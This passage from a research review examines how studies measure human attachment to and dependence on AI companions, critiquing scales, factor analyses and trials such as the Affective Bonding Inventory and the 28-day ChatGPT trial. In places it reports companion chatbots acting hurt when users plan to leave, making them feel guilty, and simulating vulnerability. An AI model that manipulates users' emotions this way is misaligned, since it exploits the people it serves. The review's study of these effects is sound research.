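Cheng and Yu found that users higher in attachment anxiety were more attached to AI (β = 0.44) and those higher in avoidance were less attached (β = −0.53). Both links are much stronger than those Yang and Oshio found between people's attachment style with other people and their attachment style with AI. The findings may still be compatible, because Cheng and Yu measured how attached users were, while Yang and Oshio measured how anxious or avoidant users were towards AI. Using "attachment to AI" for both measures makes studies seem to disagree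 more than they do.

### The Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory

The scales described so far began with theories or questionnaires about other relationships. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (May 2026) instead started from what users said about their bonds.

The researchers interviewed 52 people in China who used AI for more than practical tasks. They asked how each relationship had developed, whether the AI seemed to care, and how it would feel if the AI became unavailable or lost all memory of their chats. One participant had logged in on a new phone and found that the AI no longer remembered their conversations, which felt "like losing a close friend I'd known for years".

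Coders picked out 477 passages and sorted them into 48 themes and then six broader groups. Two coders working separately on six of the interviews agreed on 76.5% of their codes. The paper doesn't correct this figure for chance agreement, which would be low with so many themes to choose from.

The choice of interviewees probably affected the result more. Forty-five of the 52 were women, and 35 described the AI as a romantic partner. If most of them had called it a friend, the researchers might have written fewer items about romance. Separation was also bound to come up because the interviewers asked about it directly.

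The team turned the themes into 51 items. After three experts reviewed the items, the team dropped two and reworded others. They then surveyed 673 users about the AI each used most. Of these users, 474 saw that AI as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member. The team ran an exploratory factor analysis on a random half of this group, which left 20 items on four factors, and tested that structure on the other half.

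The six groups of themes became four factors. Beliefs that the AI has a mind of its own and that the relationship is real merged into "emotional realism". Items about reacting emotionally to the AI were split between two factors. Those about hurt and fear went into "separation anxiety", and those about trying to comfort the AI went into "emotional investment".

The table gives each factor's alpha and its correlations with Yang and Oshio's two scores among the 474 users.

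| Factor | Example of what users agree with | Alpha | Anxiety toward AI | Avoidance toward AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me" | .82 | .41 | −.37 |
| Separation anxiety | They would be heartbroken if an update stopped the AI recognising them | .80 | .39 | −.29 |
| Emotional investment | "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI" | .76 | .40 | −.35 |
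| Romantic intimacy | "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI" | .77 | .53 | −.26 |
| All 20 items | | .91 | .54 | −.38 |

The four-factor model fitted acceptably, with an RMSEA of .056. Its CFI of .919 is above the researchers' cut-off of .90 but below the stricter .95. A single-factor model fitted much worse (CFI = .827).

The researchers measured only anxiety toward the AI, so the correlation of .54 doesn't show that people who are anxious in their human relationships bond more with AI. Among the separate factors, Yang and Oshio's anxiety score correlates most strongly with romantic intimacy (.53). Its correlation with separation anxiety is lower (.39), and with 474 people the gap is unlikely to be chance. That pattern would be surprising if the score measured fear of losing the AI, but it fits the wording of the anxiety items, which are mostly about wanting affection and commitment.

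The paper also describes these answers incorrectly. It states that users rated Yang and Oshio's items from 1 to 5, yet reports an average anxiety score of 5.37. The researchers probably kept the original seven-point scale. If so, the correlations are unchanged, but these users were far more anxious towards AI than Yang and Oshio's participants, who averaged 2.26.

The inventory covers more than attachment. Agreeing that the AI may be conscious raises a user's total score, although people can be attached to something they know has no feelings. In the interviews, 14 of the 52 participants acknowledged that the AI was a program driven by data, and some of them still felt that it cared. The inventory also counts both confiding in the AI and comforting it when it seems upset as emotional investment. Attachment theory separates these, treating seeking comfort as the child's role and giving it as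 the parent's. De Freitas argues that AI companions invite users to do both, partly by simulating vulnerability.

The separation anxiety factor also includes an item about feeling angry or upset when the AI fails to understand the user. Its wording doesn't describe separation anxiety, because people can feel that way about a partner sitting next to them.

### Why tool users score low

To check the inventory's validity, the researchers compared users who saw the AI in different ways. Average scores, out of 5, were:

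- 2.23 among the 199 who called the AI a tool or assistant
- 3.59 among the 97 who called it a confidant or emotional outlet
- 4.17 among the 377 who called it a friend, romantic partner or family member

These labels account for 62% of the variation in scores, a very large share for a psychological scale. But the comparison is partly circular, because the label and the score are two answers to nearly the same question. Someone who has just described the AI as a tool can hardly agree that "the emotional connection between me and the AI is mutual", just as someone who has called it a girlfriend can hardly deny enjoying intimate interactions with it. The original pool of items even included one about regarding the AI as a friend, partner or family member "rather than merely a tool", though it didn't make the final version.

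Participants chose a label at the start of the survey, which may have widened the gap by encouraging them to give answers consistent with it. The researchers also used quotas to recruit enough people of each type, so the 62% partly reflects those quotas.

Even without these problems, the comparison couldn't show that researchers learn more from the inventory than from asking users what the AI is to them.

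Scores varied much more among users who called the AI a tool (a standard deviation of 0.98) than among those who called it a friend or partner (0.39). Some users who chose "tool" may have had more of a bond than the label suggests, like the Elon respondent who called AI "just a tool" and then a companion. Following up the "tool" group would test the inventory better, because some of these users have scores that don't match their label. If the high scorers in this group were more upset than the low scorers when their AI changed, the score would have added information that the label didn't provide.

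The total score was less strongly related to other information about users. It correlated at .44 with the share of conversations that users described as emotional and at .27 with daily time spent talking to the AI. Both measures are self-reported, but they depend less on what the user calls the relationship. Users of role-play and companion apps also scored about half a standard deviation higher than users of general assistants, even among those who had already described a bond.

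### Separation distress, imagined and real

Most items on separation ask users to predict how they would feel. People may overestimate their distress because the question makes them picture a loss, or underestimate it because they have never thought about losing the chatbot. Researchers can avoid both errors by measuring distress when users actually lose the chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and eager to build a relationship for some people and cold and formal for others. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended.

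Sadness was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. Because users were randomly assigned to a version, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects separation distress. The effect was largest with moderately warm versions, not the warmest.

Distress also rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, though mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A measure of separation distress should rise at that point. The rise is weaker evidence that attachment grew steadily over the month, since it may reflect the coming loss of access rather than a deepening bond.

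Kirk and colleagues also tracked how well people felt the AI understood them, which they counted as another marker of attachment. It fell by 1.7 points a week. An average of the two markers would have barely changed, and a researcher who used it might have concluded that attachment wasn't changing.

At the end of the study, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, which provided a behavioural measure alongside their ratings. The 44% who did so reported much more separation distress than those who left without a goodbye (65.6 compared with 35.9). In a parallel study where people talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

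But people say goodbye for other reasons too. Participants with the coldest version said goodbye at a high rate, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Overall, goodbyes were no more common with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, or to see whether the AI would become friendlier.

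Real losses provide stronger tests because users formed the bonds themselves. Lakhan summarises a 2026 study in which De Freitas and colleagues examined Replika's removal of erotic role-play and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. The study drew on 54,861 online posts and seven surveys with 1,452 participants. Users reported sadness, feeling they had lost a friend or partner, and trying to restore the earlier companion. These accounts show that such grief occurs, but the posts may overrepresent it because users who felt nothing had little reason to post.

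A user's grief at losing a companion may also come from losing a record of past conversations, a useful assistant or a service they had paid for. Lakhan proposes an experiment that could separate these causes by comparing a familiar persona with an unfamiliar assistant that is equally capable, responds as quickly and has access to the same information. Users who cared only about the help should be content with either, so those who still wanted the familiar persona back would be showing a preference for a particular partner, which existing questionnaires mostly don't measure.

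## Dependence and how it differs from heavy use

People can miss someone without depending on them, and depend on something they feel no affection for. A widow may grieve for years while running a business, and a smoker may need cigarettes without being fond of them. Dependence on AI becomes a problem when the reliance is hard to reduce or interferes with the rest of life. But questionnaires on dependence often combine four different things:

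- Hours of use: a retired man chats with fictional characters for four hours a day, but happily skips it when his grandchildren visit.
- Reliance for tasks: a student can't start an essay without ChatGPT, but feels nothing for it.
- Emotional dependence: a woman can't calm down after an argument until she has talked to her companion, even if that takes only ten minutes.
- Loss of control with harm: a boy has tried several times to stop, and is failing at school because he chats all night.

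Some scales measure several kinds of dependence separately. In *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) proposed separate scores for emotional dependence, loss of control and two kinds of task reliance (handing work over to AI and letting it do one's thinking). The four-part structure fitted well in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, a study that used the scale (CFI = .955, RMSEA = .052), and each part had an alpha of .87 to .89. However, a student with an exam the next day could agree with one of the emotional items, "I feel uneasy or insecure without the help of AI", without feeling any bond with the AI.

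Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that the name of the problem often didn't match what the questions measured. Several studies of "dependence" defined it as addiction or compulsive use. When the reviewers regrouped the studies by the content of their questions, they found three types of problem with different correlates. Compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and low self-esteem. Overreliance on AI for thinking was associated with academic stress and with poorer performance when AI was unavailable. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness and anxious attachment. These differences are a good reason to keep the scores separate, though most of the studies were one-time surveys and more than half used college or university students.

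Even a scale with separate scores may not measure dependence. For *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 British adults and found two factors with six items each. "Instrumental dependency" is reliance on a language model for decisions and mental work. "Relationship dependency" is a tendency to see the model as socially meaningful, sentient or like a companion. This second factor describes how someone views the AI, and a person with that view may still be able to go a month without using it.

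### Griffiths' six components

Most attempts to measure loss of control and harm borrow from addiction research. In their Reddit study, Agarwal and colleagues used Griffiths' six components as the signs of addiction. Griffiths developed these components for activities such as gambling, exercise and video gaming. In *Is "Loss of Control" Always a Consequence of Addiction?* (2013), he counts any activity that meets all six as an addiction.

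The table pairs each component with an item from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The items come from the version used in the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The pairing is approximate because the scale is based on a similar list, the psychiatric criteria for internet gaming disorder. The last column gives an ordinary counterpart in relationships between people.

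| Component | Meaning | Item about the chatbot | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour | "I constantly have thoughts related to the chatbot lingering in my mind" | Falling in love |
| Mood modification | It provides a high or an escape | "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" | Visiting a sister when you feel low |
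| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" | A new couple who meet weekly, then daily |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when unable to do it | "I experience anxiety or irritability when unable to access the chatbot" | Missing a husband who is away |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with other people, other activities or oneself | "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of the chatbot" | Neglecting old friends for a new partner |
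| Relapse | The person returns to the old pattern after a period of control | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" | Going back to an ex |

The last column shows why some researchers object to using these criteria for relationships. Someone newly in love or mourning a partner could meet several of the criteria without being ill. Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that clinical criteria risk treating useful or adaptive behaviour as a disorder.

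The objection is strongest against studies that treat each component as a sign of addiction by itself, or that average the components. It is weaker against Griffiths' own rule, which requires all six criteria, because few happy couples would meet them all, including conflict and relapse. But his rule may conflict with his argument that people can be addicted without losing control. His example is workaholics who love their work, harm their families and never try to cut down. Someone who has never tried to stop can't relapse, so these workaholics would seem not to meet the relapse criterion.

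A contented user who spends every evening with an AI partner and has let her friendships lapse can truthfully deny having failed to stop if she has never tried. Griffiths suggests that "loss of prudence" describes workaholics in a similar position better than loss of control. But applying even that label to the AI user means assuming that her friendships were worth more to her than the evenings, which she may dispute. Researchers can measure both lapsed friendships and failed attempts to stop, but they should score them separately.

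### A scale for comfort and a scale for harm

In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) present a five-item scale meant to separate emotional dependence from task use and time spent. Their preprint, *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots*, defines emotional dependence as a tendency to rely on chatbots for comfort, emotional relief and a feeling of being understood.

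The researchers surveyed 5,855 Chinese adolescents and randomly split them in half. After an exploratory factor analysis of the first half, they dropped one weak item, and the other five loaded on a single factor (.78 to .86). A confirmatory analysis of the second half supported the single factor (CFI = .98). Alpha was .89.

The fit may be worse than the CFI suggests. The loadings, sample size and other fit figures imply an RMSEA of about .11, which would indicate poor fit. But RMSEA tends to be high for short scales with strongly correlated items, so a single score may still be reasonable. The misfit may just come from two items that are nearly the same.

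The scale also passed tests of measurement invariance across sex and stage of schooling. The items formed one factor in every group, and each item was related to that factor equally strongly across groups. Pupils with the same level of emotional dependence also gave similar answers whatever their group. Researchers can therefore compare average scores across these groups with little concern that the questions work differently in each. The tests don't show whether adults or users of companion apps would understand the items in the same way.

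Scores on the scale correlated at .67 with a measure of general chatbot dependence, so the two share about 45% of their variation. That is a lot of overlap for a scale meant to isolate one kind of dependence. Some of the overlap may reflect a real link, because a pupil who relies on a chatbot for homework has more chances to confide in it.

The scale may not measure dependence at all. A girl who turns to a chatbot for comfort after a bad day and feels understood should score fairly high by the researchers' definition, even if she could easily talk to her mother instead. The definition is close to what attachment researchers call a safe haven, and it includes neither difficulty cutting down nor harm.

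The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has almost the opposite emphasis. Six of its 11 items concern harm or loss of control: lost sleep, procrastination, lost interest in other activities, hiding the extent of use, failed attempts to cut down, and excessive use despite problems. The other five cover lingering thoughts about the chatbot, opening it without meaning to, anxiety without it, spending more and more time on it, and turning to it when anxious.

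Averaging all 11 items can hide which kind of problem a person has. A woman with an AI boyfriend might give the maximum score of 5 to the five items on thoughts, habits and feelings, but 1 to all six items on harm and control. A student who uses ChatGPT to put off his work might give 1 to the first five items and 4 or 5 to each of the other six. Both could average 2.8, even though his use is harming his life and hers is not, and only she has much of a bond.

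Other scales report these parts separately. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides 20 items into uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. With separate scores, a researcher could at least see that the woman scores high on mood modification and the student on negative impacts.

The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale is at the other extreme. According to Yankouskaya and colleagues, it covers information-seeking, getting tasks done and intensity of use. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, a study of 200 students in Paraguay, supported combining the items into one score (alpha = .83). A student could score high just by using a chatbot for every assignment, so a finding of "chatbot dependence" on this scale may have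 nothing to do with companionship.

### The 28-day trial

Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, ran one of the few experiments to measure emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations about their own experiences and feelings, non-personal conversations on topics such as budgeting, or open-ended conversations. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days but could chat for longer.

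To measure emotional dependence, the researchers took five items from the "craving" part of a scale about relationships with other people and reworded them for a chatbot. One is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available". Another describes feeling an "unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot "distances itself from me". A boyfriend might do this by not answering calls, but it is unclear what it would mean with ChatGPT. Participants also had to judge whether they needed the chatbot more than other people need theirs, which few of them could know.

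According to the paper's revised abstract, neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness or contact with other people. The full text also describes differences between the groups, including lower dependence with voice than with text, but these are weak evidence because the overall effects were not significant.

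People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse results on all four outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned them to use it more. Heavy use may have made people more dependent, but people who were lonely or already dependent may also have chosen to chat for longer. For problematic use, part of the link comes from the scale itself, which includes items on whether people spend "excessive time" on the chatbot and whether that time is growing.

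After adjusting for earlier dependence scores, participants who trusted the chatbot more ended the study more emotionally dependent on it (β = 0.13), as did those who had used companion chatbots before (β = 0.12). The researchers measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell whether it came before the dependence.

The trial found no effect, but all the participants used a chatbot, so it didn't test whether using one makes people more dependent or lonely than not using one. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the trial, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row. People who found the chatbot easy to skip were therefore more likely to be missing from the data. The researchers also watched for extreme use and saw none, so the trial provides little evidence about people who chat all night.

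The dependence items are also extreme. Few people are likely to feel that they couldn't bear to lose ChatGPT after a month of short daily chats, whatever voice it has. Kirk and colleagues measured a milder reaction, sadness at the end of conversations, which may be why their trial did find an effect of the chatbot's manner.

Later work hasn't settled the question of cause. The year-long study of Character.AI users ran much longer, but its mixed intensity score can't separate dependence from heavy use. In July 2026, Dagnino and colleagues still called for more longitudinal and experimental studies.

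### Teenagers who write about overreliance

The clearest accounts of loss of control come from young users. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. One teenager described chatting at home and through every school break, and skipping classes to keep chatting. Another had spent 89 hours on screen in a week, nearly 13 hours a day. A third teenager had stopped drawing and writing.

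The researchers coded the posts for Griffiths' six components and found all six in the collection. The commonest codes were:

- frustration with one's own use (18.9% of posts)
- feeling attached to the chatbots (13.5%)
- putting Character.AI before everything else (12.6%)

Only 4.7% described a relapse. These percentages don't show how common overreliance is among teenagers, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "quit".

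They also don't show that any one teenager was addicted by Griffiths' definition, which requires all six components in the same person. The study found the components across posts by 291 users, 268 of whom contributed only one post. One user's post may describe a relapse and another's lost sleep.

The objection about love and grief also applies to some of the codes. The most common code under "withdrawal" was being upset or frustrated with updates (6.9%), which includes grief over deleted characters. Thinking about the app after quitting, which is much closer to the usual meaning of withdrawal, appeared in only 1.6% of posts. Feeling attached to a chatbot counted towards salience, although someone can feel attached to a chatbot without it dominating their life.

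Mood modification was the least common component in the study of teenagers (4.1%) but the most common in the Reddit study by Agarwal and colleagues. Differences in how the researchers searched for and coded posts could explain this. Agarwal's team looked for exchanges in which a companion met a user's needs, while the study of teenagers coded using Character.AI to cope (12.3%) separately, as a reason for starting.

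Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, extended the work to 3,930 posts about several chatbots. They used a language model to identify posts probably written by teenagers, based on clues such as mentions of school and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its "teenager" labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

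The larger study is most useful for defining dependence by what becomes less important than the chatbot, as well as by how often someone uses it. In its example, a user gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people while using the chatbot almost every day. Researchers could ask about those losses in a questionnaire without first asking whether the user thinks the time was excessive.

Some users also described staying for a reason closer to obligation than to craving, which the problematic-use items don't cover. Their chatbots acted hurt when they said they would be away, and one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. Someone who keeps returning for this reason might deny having lingering thoughts or anxiety without the chatbot and still find it very hard to leave.

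Other posts described benefits. One user said the app had helped with their mental health until age restrictions cut off access. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Such a rule ends both harmful and helpful use, and researchers couldn't tell from hours of use which kind a teenager had lost.

### Strong bonds and difficulty adapting

Some dependence is part of a good relationship between people. Couples rely on each other for comfort, and we don't usually call that a disorder. Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026), in *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, argue that something similar can happen with AI. They analysed 1,131 online posts and surveyed 610 people. A companion's warmth and availability were associated with a "positive" dependence, which was linked to less vulnerability and better well-being. The AI's emotional abilities and the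 company's control over the AI were associated with a sense of unequal power, which was linked to more vulnerability and worse well-being.

If that pattern holds, the strength of a bond may matter less than who can change or end it. But a survey can't show that positive dependence improves well-being, because people who are already doing well may describe their companions more favourably.

Lakhan proposes a way to study harmful bonds without treating every strong one as harmful. He uses the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for repeated difficulty in adjusting one's engagement with a particular AI partner, together with lasting and clinically significant distress or impairment. He presents it as a hypothesis for research and not as a diagnosis. He also wants researchers to measure three things separately:

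- attachment strength, such as closeness and a preference for a familiar persona
- flexibility, or how well the user can pause, attend to other goals and adapt when the AI changes
- consequences, such as lasting distress, lost sleep and neglected responsibilities

Two users who are equally close to their companions could get the same attachment score. One grieves when an update changes her companion's personality but keeps working, sleeping and seeing friends. The other wants to spend the evening with her children but stays in the chat instead, and she loses sleep night after night. Only the second user shows the pattern that concerns Lakhan.

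Researchers could measure flexibility by asking users which goals matter to them, then recording over several weeks whether they pause the chat when it conflicts with one of those goals. This avoids treating long hours as a problem if the user has nothing they would rather do. Researchers would also need to know what alternatives each user has. A housebound person who talks to an AI all day may have few other ways to get company, and would look inflexible if researchers ignored that.

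The proposal depends on measuring flexibility separately from consequences. If researchers define dysregulation as losing sleep over a chatbot and then report that it predicts poor sleep, they have measured the same thing twice.

### Telling it from grief

Dependence is hardest to identify when a companion changes or disappears. Crying for days, searching for a replacement and trying to restore the old persona could all be signs of inflexibility, but people also do these things when they lose someone they love. Lakhan accepts that none of these is enough evidence of dysregulation, and no one has established how long the distress would have to last to count as dysregulation.

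Researchers could help distinguish dependence from grief by measuring flexibility before any loss. If a user repeatedly wants to pause and can't while the companion is still available, grief isn't the explanation. Researchers could then wait for an update or a shutdown and see who is still struggling months later. If dependence contributes to the distress, users who were inflexible beforehand should have more lasting problems with sleep, work or relationships than flexible users with equally strong bonds. If the strength of the bond explained the later distress just as well, grief would be the simpler explanation.

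A comparison with ordinary service failures would help separate inflexibility and slow recovery from distress over practical losses. Researchers would also have to account for earlier depression and anxiety, which could cause both.

The proposal also has to improve on existing scales. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh and colleagues developed in six studies of 1,333 people, already covers preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences. It doesn't require a bond with a particular persona, so measuring difficulty adapting to the loss of one companion might add information. But Lakhan concedes that his distinction would have limited value if scores on a scale like this predicted the later problems equally well.

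## Whether the dimensions can be told apart

Suppose Maya is very fond of her AI companion, and a questionnaire asks whether she trusts it, feels supported by it, loves it and would miss it. She may consider each question separately, or she may agree with all of them simply because she likes the companion. In the second case, the researcher would still get four differently named scores, each of which could have a high alpha, but all four would measure the same general warmth.

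A high correlation between two scores doesn't prove that they measure the same thing. People usually trust those who support them, so we would expect trust and support to be related even if they are different things. Researchers therefore need a way to judge when a correlation is too high to treat the two scores as separate measures.

### One factor or several

Researchers usually start by fitting two models to the same answers, one that ties every item to a single factor and one that allows several. The model with several factors always fits at least as well because it has more free parameters, so researchers check whether it fits better by more than chance would explain.

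Banks compared one-factor and two-factor models of the Machine Companionship Scale. Chi-square, a measure of misfit, was 257.43 lower for the two-factor model. That model required only one extra estimate, the correlation between the factors, so a drop of 3.84 would have been statistically significant.

This is strong evidence against a single factor, but the test only rules out a correlation of exactly 1. In a large sample, two factors that correlate at .95 can still pass as distinct. The size of the correlation is more informative. It was .70 in Banks's first sample and .77 in the second, where the two factors share 59% of their variance (.77 squared). The two samples probably agree more closely than these figures suggest, because the .70 seems to be a correlation between ordinary scores, which contain random error. Correcting for that error raises it to about .76.

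The Affective Bonding Inventory has four factors, which correlate with one another at .57 to .81. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* compares three models on the 237 users in its confirmatory sample. One is a bifactor model, in which every item reflects both a general factor (here, the overall bond) and one specific factor, such as separation anxiety. The bifactor model is the most direct way to look for general warmth, because it separates what all the items share from what only the items in one group share.

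| Model | Quantities estimated | CFI | RMSEA | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 40 | .827 | .080 | 10,690.0 | 10,551.3 |
| Four correlated factors | 46 | .919 | .056 | 10,556.3 | 10,396.8 |
| Bifactor | 60 | .937 | .051 | 10,573.7 | 10,365.6 |

BIC and AIC both add a penalty for complexity to a model's misfit, and lower values are better. BIC's penalty for each estimated quantity is the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 5.47 for 237 people. The bifactor model has about 59 points less misfit than the four-factor model, but its 14 extra estimates add 77 points of penalty, so its BIC is about 17 points higher. AIC's penalty is only 2 points per estimate, so the bifactor model's AIC is 31 points lower.

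The researchers chose the model with four correlated factors, citing BIC. They also found that one specific factor, apparently emotional investment, was unstable once the general factor was in the model. They count this against the bifactor model, but it is also a reason to doubt the subscale, because it suggests that items about confiding in the AI and comforting it have little in common beyond the overall bond.

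### Two rules for how close is too close

The Fornell–Larcker rule requires a factor to share more variance with its own items than with any other factor. Researchers square each item's loading on the factor and average the results to get the average variance extracted (AVE), the share of the items' variance that the factor explains. The AVE must be larger than the factor's squared correlation with each of the other factors.

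Storge, the friendship style, does not meet this rule in Li and colleagues' love scale. It explains 42.1% of the variance in its own items but shares 50.8% of its variance with another style (a correlation of about .71).

The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) starts from the correlations between items:

HTMT = mean correlation across the two scales / √(mean correlation within A × mean correlation within B)

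If trust items correlate at .50 with one another, support items do too, and trust items correlate at .40 with support items, the ratio is .40 / .50 = .80. This ratio estimates how strongly trust and support would correlate if they were measured without random error. The usual limit is .85, and every pair of love styles, including those with Storge, was below it.

A scale can fail the Fornell–Larcker rule because its factor is too close to another or because its items are weak. HTMT corrects for weak items, so the two rules can disagree. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to weak items, arguing that most people scored so high on Storge (5.52 out of 7 on average) that there was little variation to explain. That is plausible, but they tested Storge only against the other five love styles. In their third sample, Storge correlated at .76 with passion from the triangular scale. Storge's alpha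 was also .76 in the first sample, so even if the passion score contained no error, the corrected correlation would be .76 / √.76 = .87, too high by the researchers' own limit to tell this friendship score apart from the passion score.

In the Affective Bonding Inventory, too, at least one pair of factors breaks the Fornell–Larcker rule, but every pair passes HTMT. The highest loading is .80, so no factor can explain more than 64% of the variation in its items, yet the two closest factors share 66% of their variation. HTMT, estimated from the published alphas and the correlations between scores, is between .60 and .79.

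A scale can also pass only narrowly. *Beyond Overlap* compares its measure of how far people include AI in the self with a scale of "AI identity". The two correlate at .71, and the square root of the new measure's AVE is just above that, at .73. But the square root of the AVE has to exceed the correlation for both scales, and the identity scale would probably fail. Its alpha of .82 over nine items implies that the square root of its AVE is only about .58.

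The most doubtful case is the emotional trust scale that Briones-Llamoctanta, Garnique Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) tested on 605 Peruvian students in *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)*. Its four subscales are authenticity, emotional validation, recognition of feelings, and a symbolic bond. A comparison with random data supported only two factors, and the items on recognition and the bond merged into one factor. The researchers kept all four subscales on theoretical grounds and report satisfactory discriminant validity. But the alpha for all 24 items is .975, close to the maximum of 1, and together with the subscale alphas it implies an average HTMT of about .86 across the six pairs of subscales.

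Passing one of these tests means little if the two things compared are obviously different. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* used attachment to AI to check that its measure of critical thinking was distinct. The two are distinct, but no one was likely to confuse them. It is harder to distinguish closely related dimensions, such as attachment and emotional dependence.

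### The answer depends on who is asked

The analyses of the Affective Bonding Inventory left out the 199 people who called their AI a tool or assistant. This was reasonable, since the scale is meant to describe bonds, but it made the factors look more distinct. Tool users scored lower on all four factors, so including them would have raised every correlation between the factors.

Scores for emotional realism and emotional investment correlate at .62 among people with a bond. What people called the AI accounts for 55% of the variation in emotional realism and 60% in emotional investment, so we estimate that the correlation would be roughly .80 in the full sample of 673.

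A survey that mixes devoted users with people who only want help with spreadsheets will tend to produce one large factor, because its respondents differ mainly in whether they have a bond at all. The same scale might separate trust from romance quite well among people who all have a bond, so researchers who want to know whether two dimensions differ should test them within that group.

### How wording creates and hides factors

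Some people tend to agree with questionnaire items whatever their content, which can make unrelated scores look related. Suppose two scales measure unrelated traits. On each scale, the trait accounts for 30% of the variation in each answer, the tendency to agree accounts for 20%, and the rest is chance. Items within the same scale then correlate at .50, and items from different scales correlate at .20 because of the tendency to agree alone. HTMT is .20 / .50 = .40, although the true correlation between the traits is zero.

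Reverse-scored items are the standard protection against habitual agreement. If half the items in each scale express distance from the AI, someone who tends to agree regardless of content raises their score on one half and lowers it on the other, and the effects roughly cancel out.

The Affective Bonding Inventory began with about a dozen such items, including "I only treat the AI as a tool to help me solve problems". In the exploratory analysis, these items formed a separate factor, and the researchers removed them all. They called it a method factor, meaning that the items went together because of how they were worded rather than what they were about.

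They may be right, but some of these items also differed in content. One was the statement that the AI is ultimately just a program, and the scoring counted agreement as a sign of a weaker bond. The interviews had already shown that people can accept this and still feel that the AI cares about them. A separate factor for knowing that the AI is a program could therefore have been a real finding, but the analysis couldn't distinguish it from an effect of wording.

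All 20 remaining items are worded so that agreement indicates a stronger bond, so habitual agreement can raise the total and the correlations between the factors. Banks's scale has the same weakness. However, the inventory's respondents did not agree with everything. The 474 users with a bond averaged 4.05 out of 5 on the inventory but only 2.07, well below the midpoint, on items from a different scale about keeping their distance from AI. This rules out habitual agreement as the whole explanation, but not general warmth, since someone who simply likes the AI would also reject the items about distance.

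Shared phrases can have a similar effect. In the video experiment by Niu and colleagues, the scales for trust, intimacy and passion each include an item on whether the participant could build a certain kind of relationship with the character "in the future". The trust item refers to a relationship of "mutual trust", the intimacy item to an "emotionally close" one, and the passion item to a "highly romantic and passionate" one. A participant who can't imagine any future with a cartoon will rate all three items low, which will raise the correlations between the scales.

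### Names that mislead

Researchers studying AI companions can easily make two common mistakes. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ.

"Emotional dependence" is an example of the first. For Wei and colleagues, it means relying on a chatbot for comfort and relief. In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, it includes feeling uneasy without AI's help, which could be help with an essay. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* uses five items on reliance, relational need and a feeling of connection, some of which come from a scale of rapport with robots. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts items on craving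 from a questionnaire about close relationships. A teenager who felt a warm connection to a chatbot but never craved it could score high on the five items and low on the craving items.

"Attachment" also means different things in different papers. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* measures it as emotional bonding and closeness. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* measures "emotional attachment" with four items that cover continuing the conversation, wanting to disclose more and relying on the assistant in the moment. People could feel all of these during one legal consultation without minding if a different assistant took over.

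Dagnino and colleagues' review of problematic use found two 2025 papers that contradict each other on basic terms. One classifies AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while the other describes dependence as generally less severe than addiction. A third study was nominally about "reliance" but examined emotional bonding. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* concludes that the existing scales measure "overlapping but non-identical targets", even though their alphas are consistently high.

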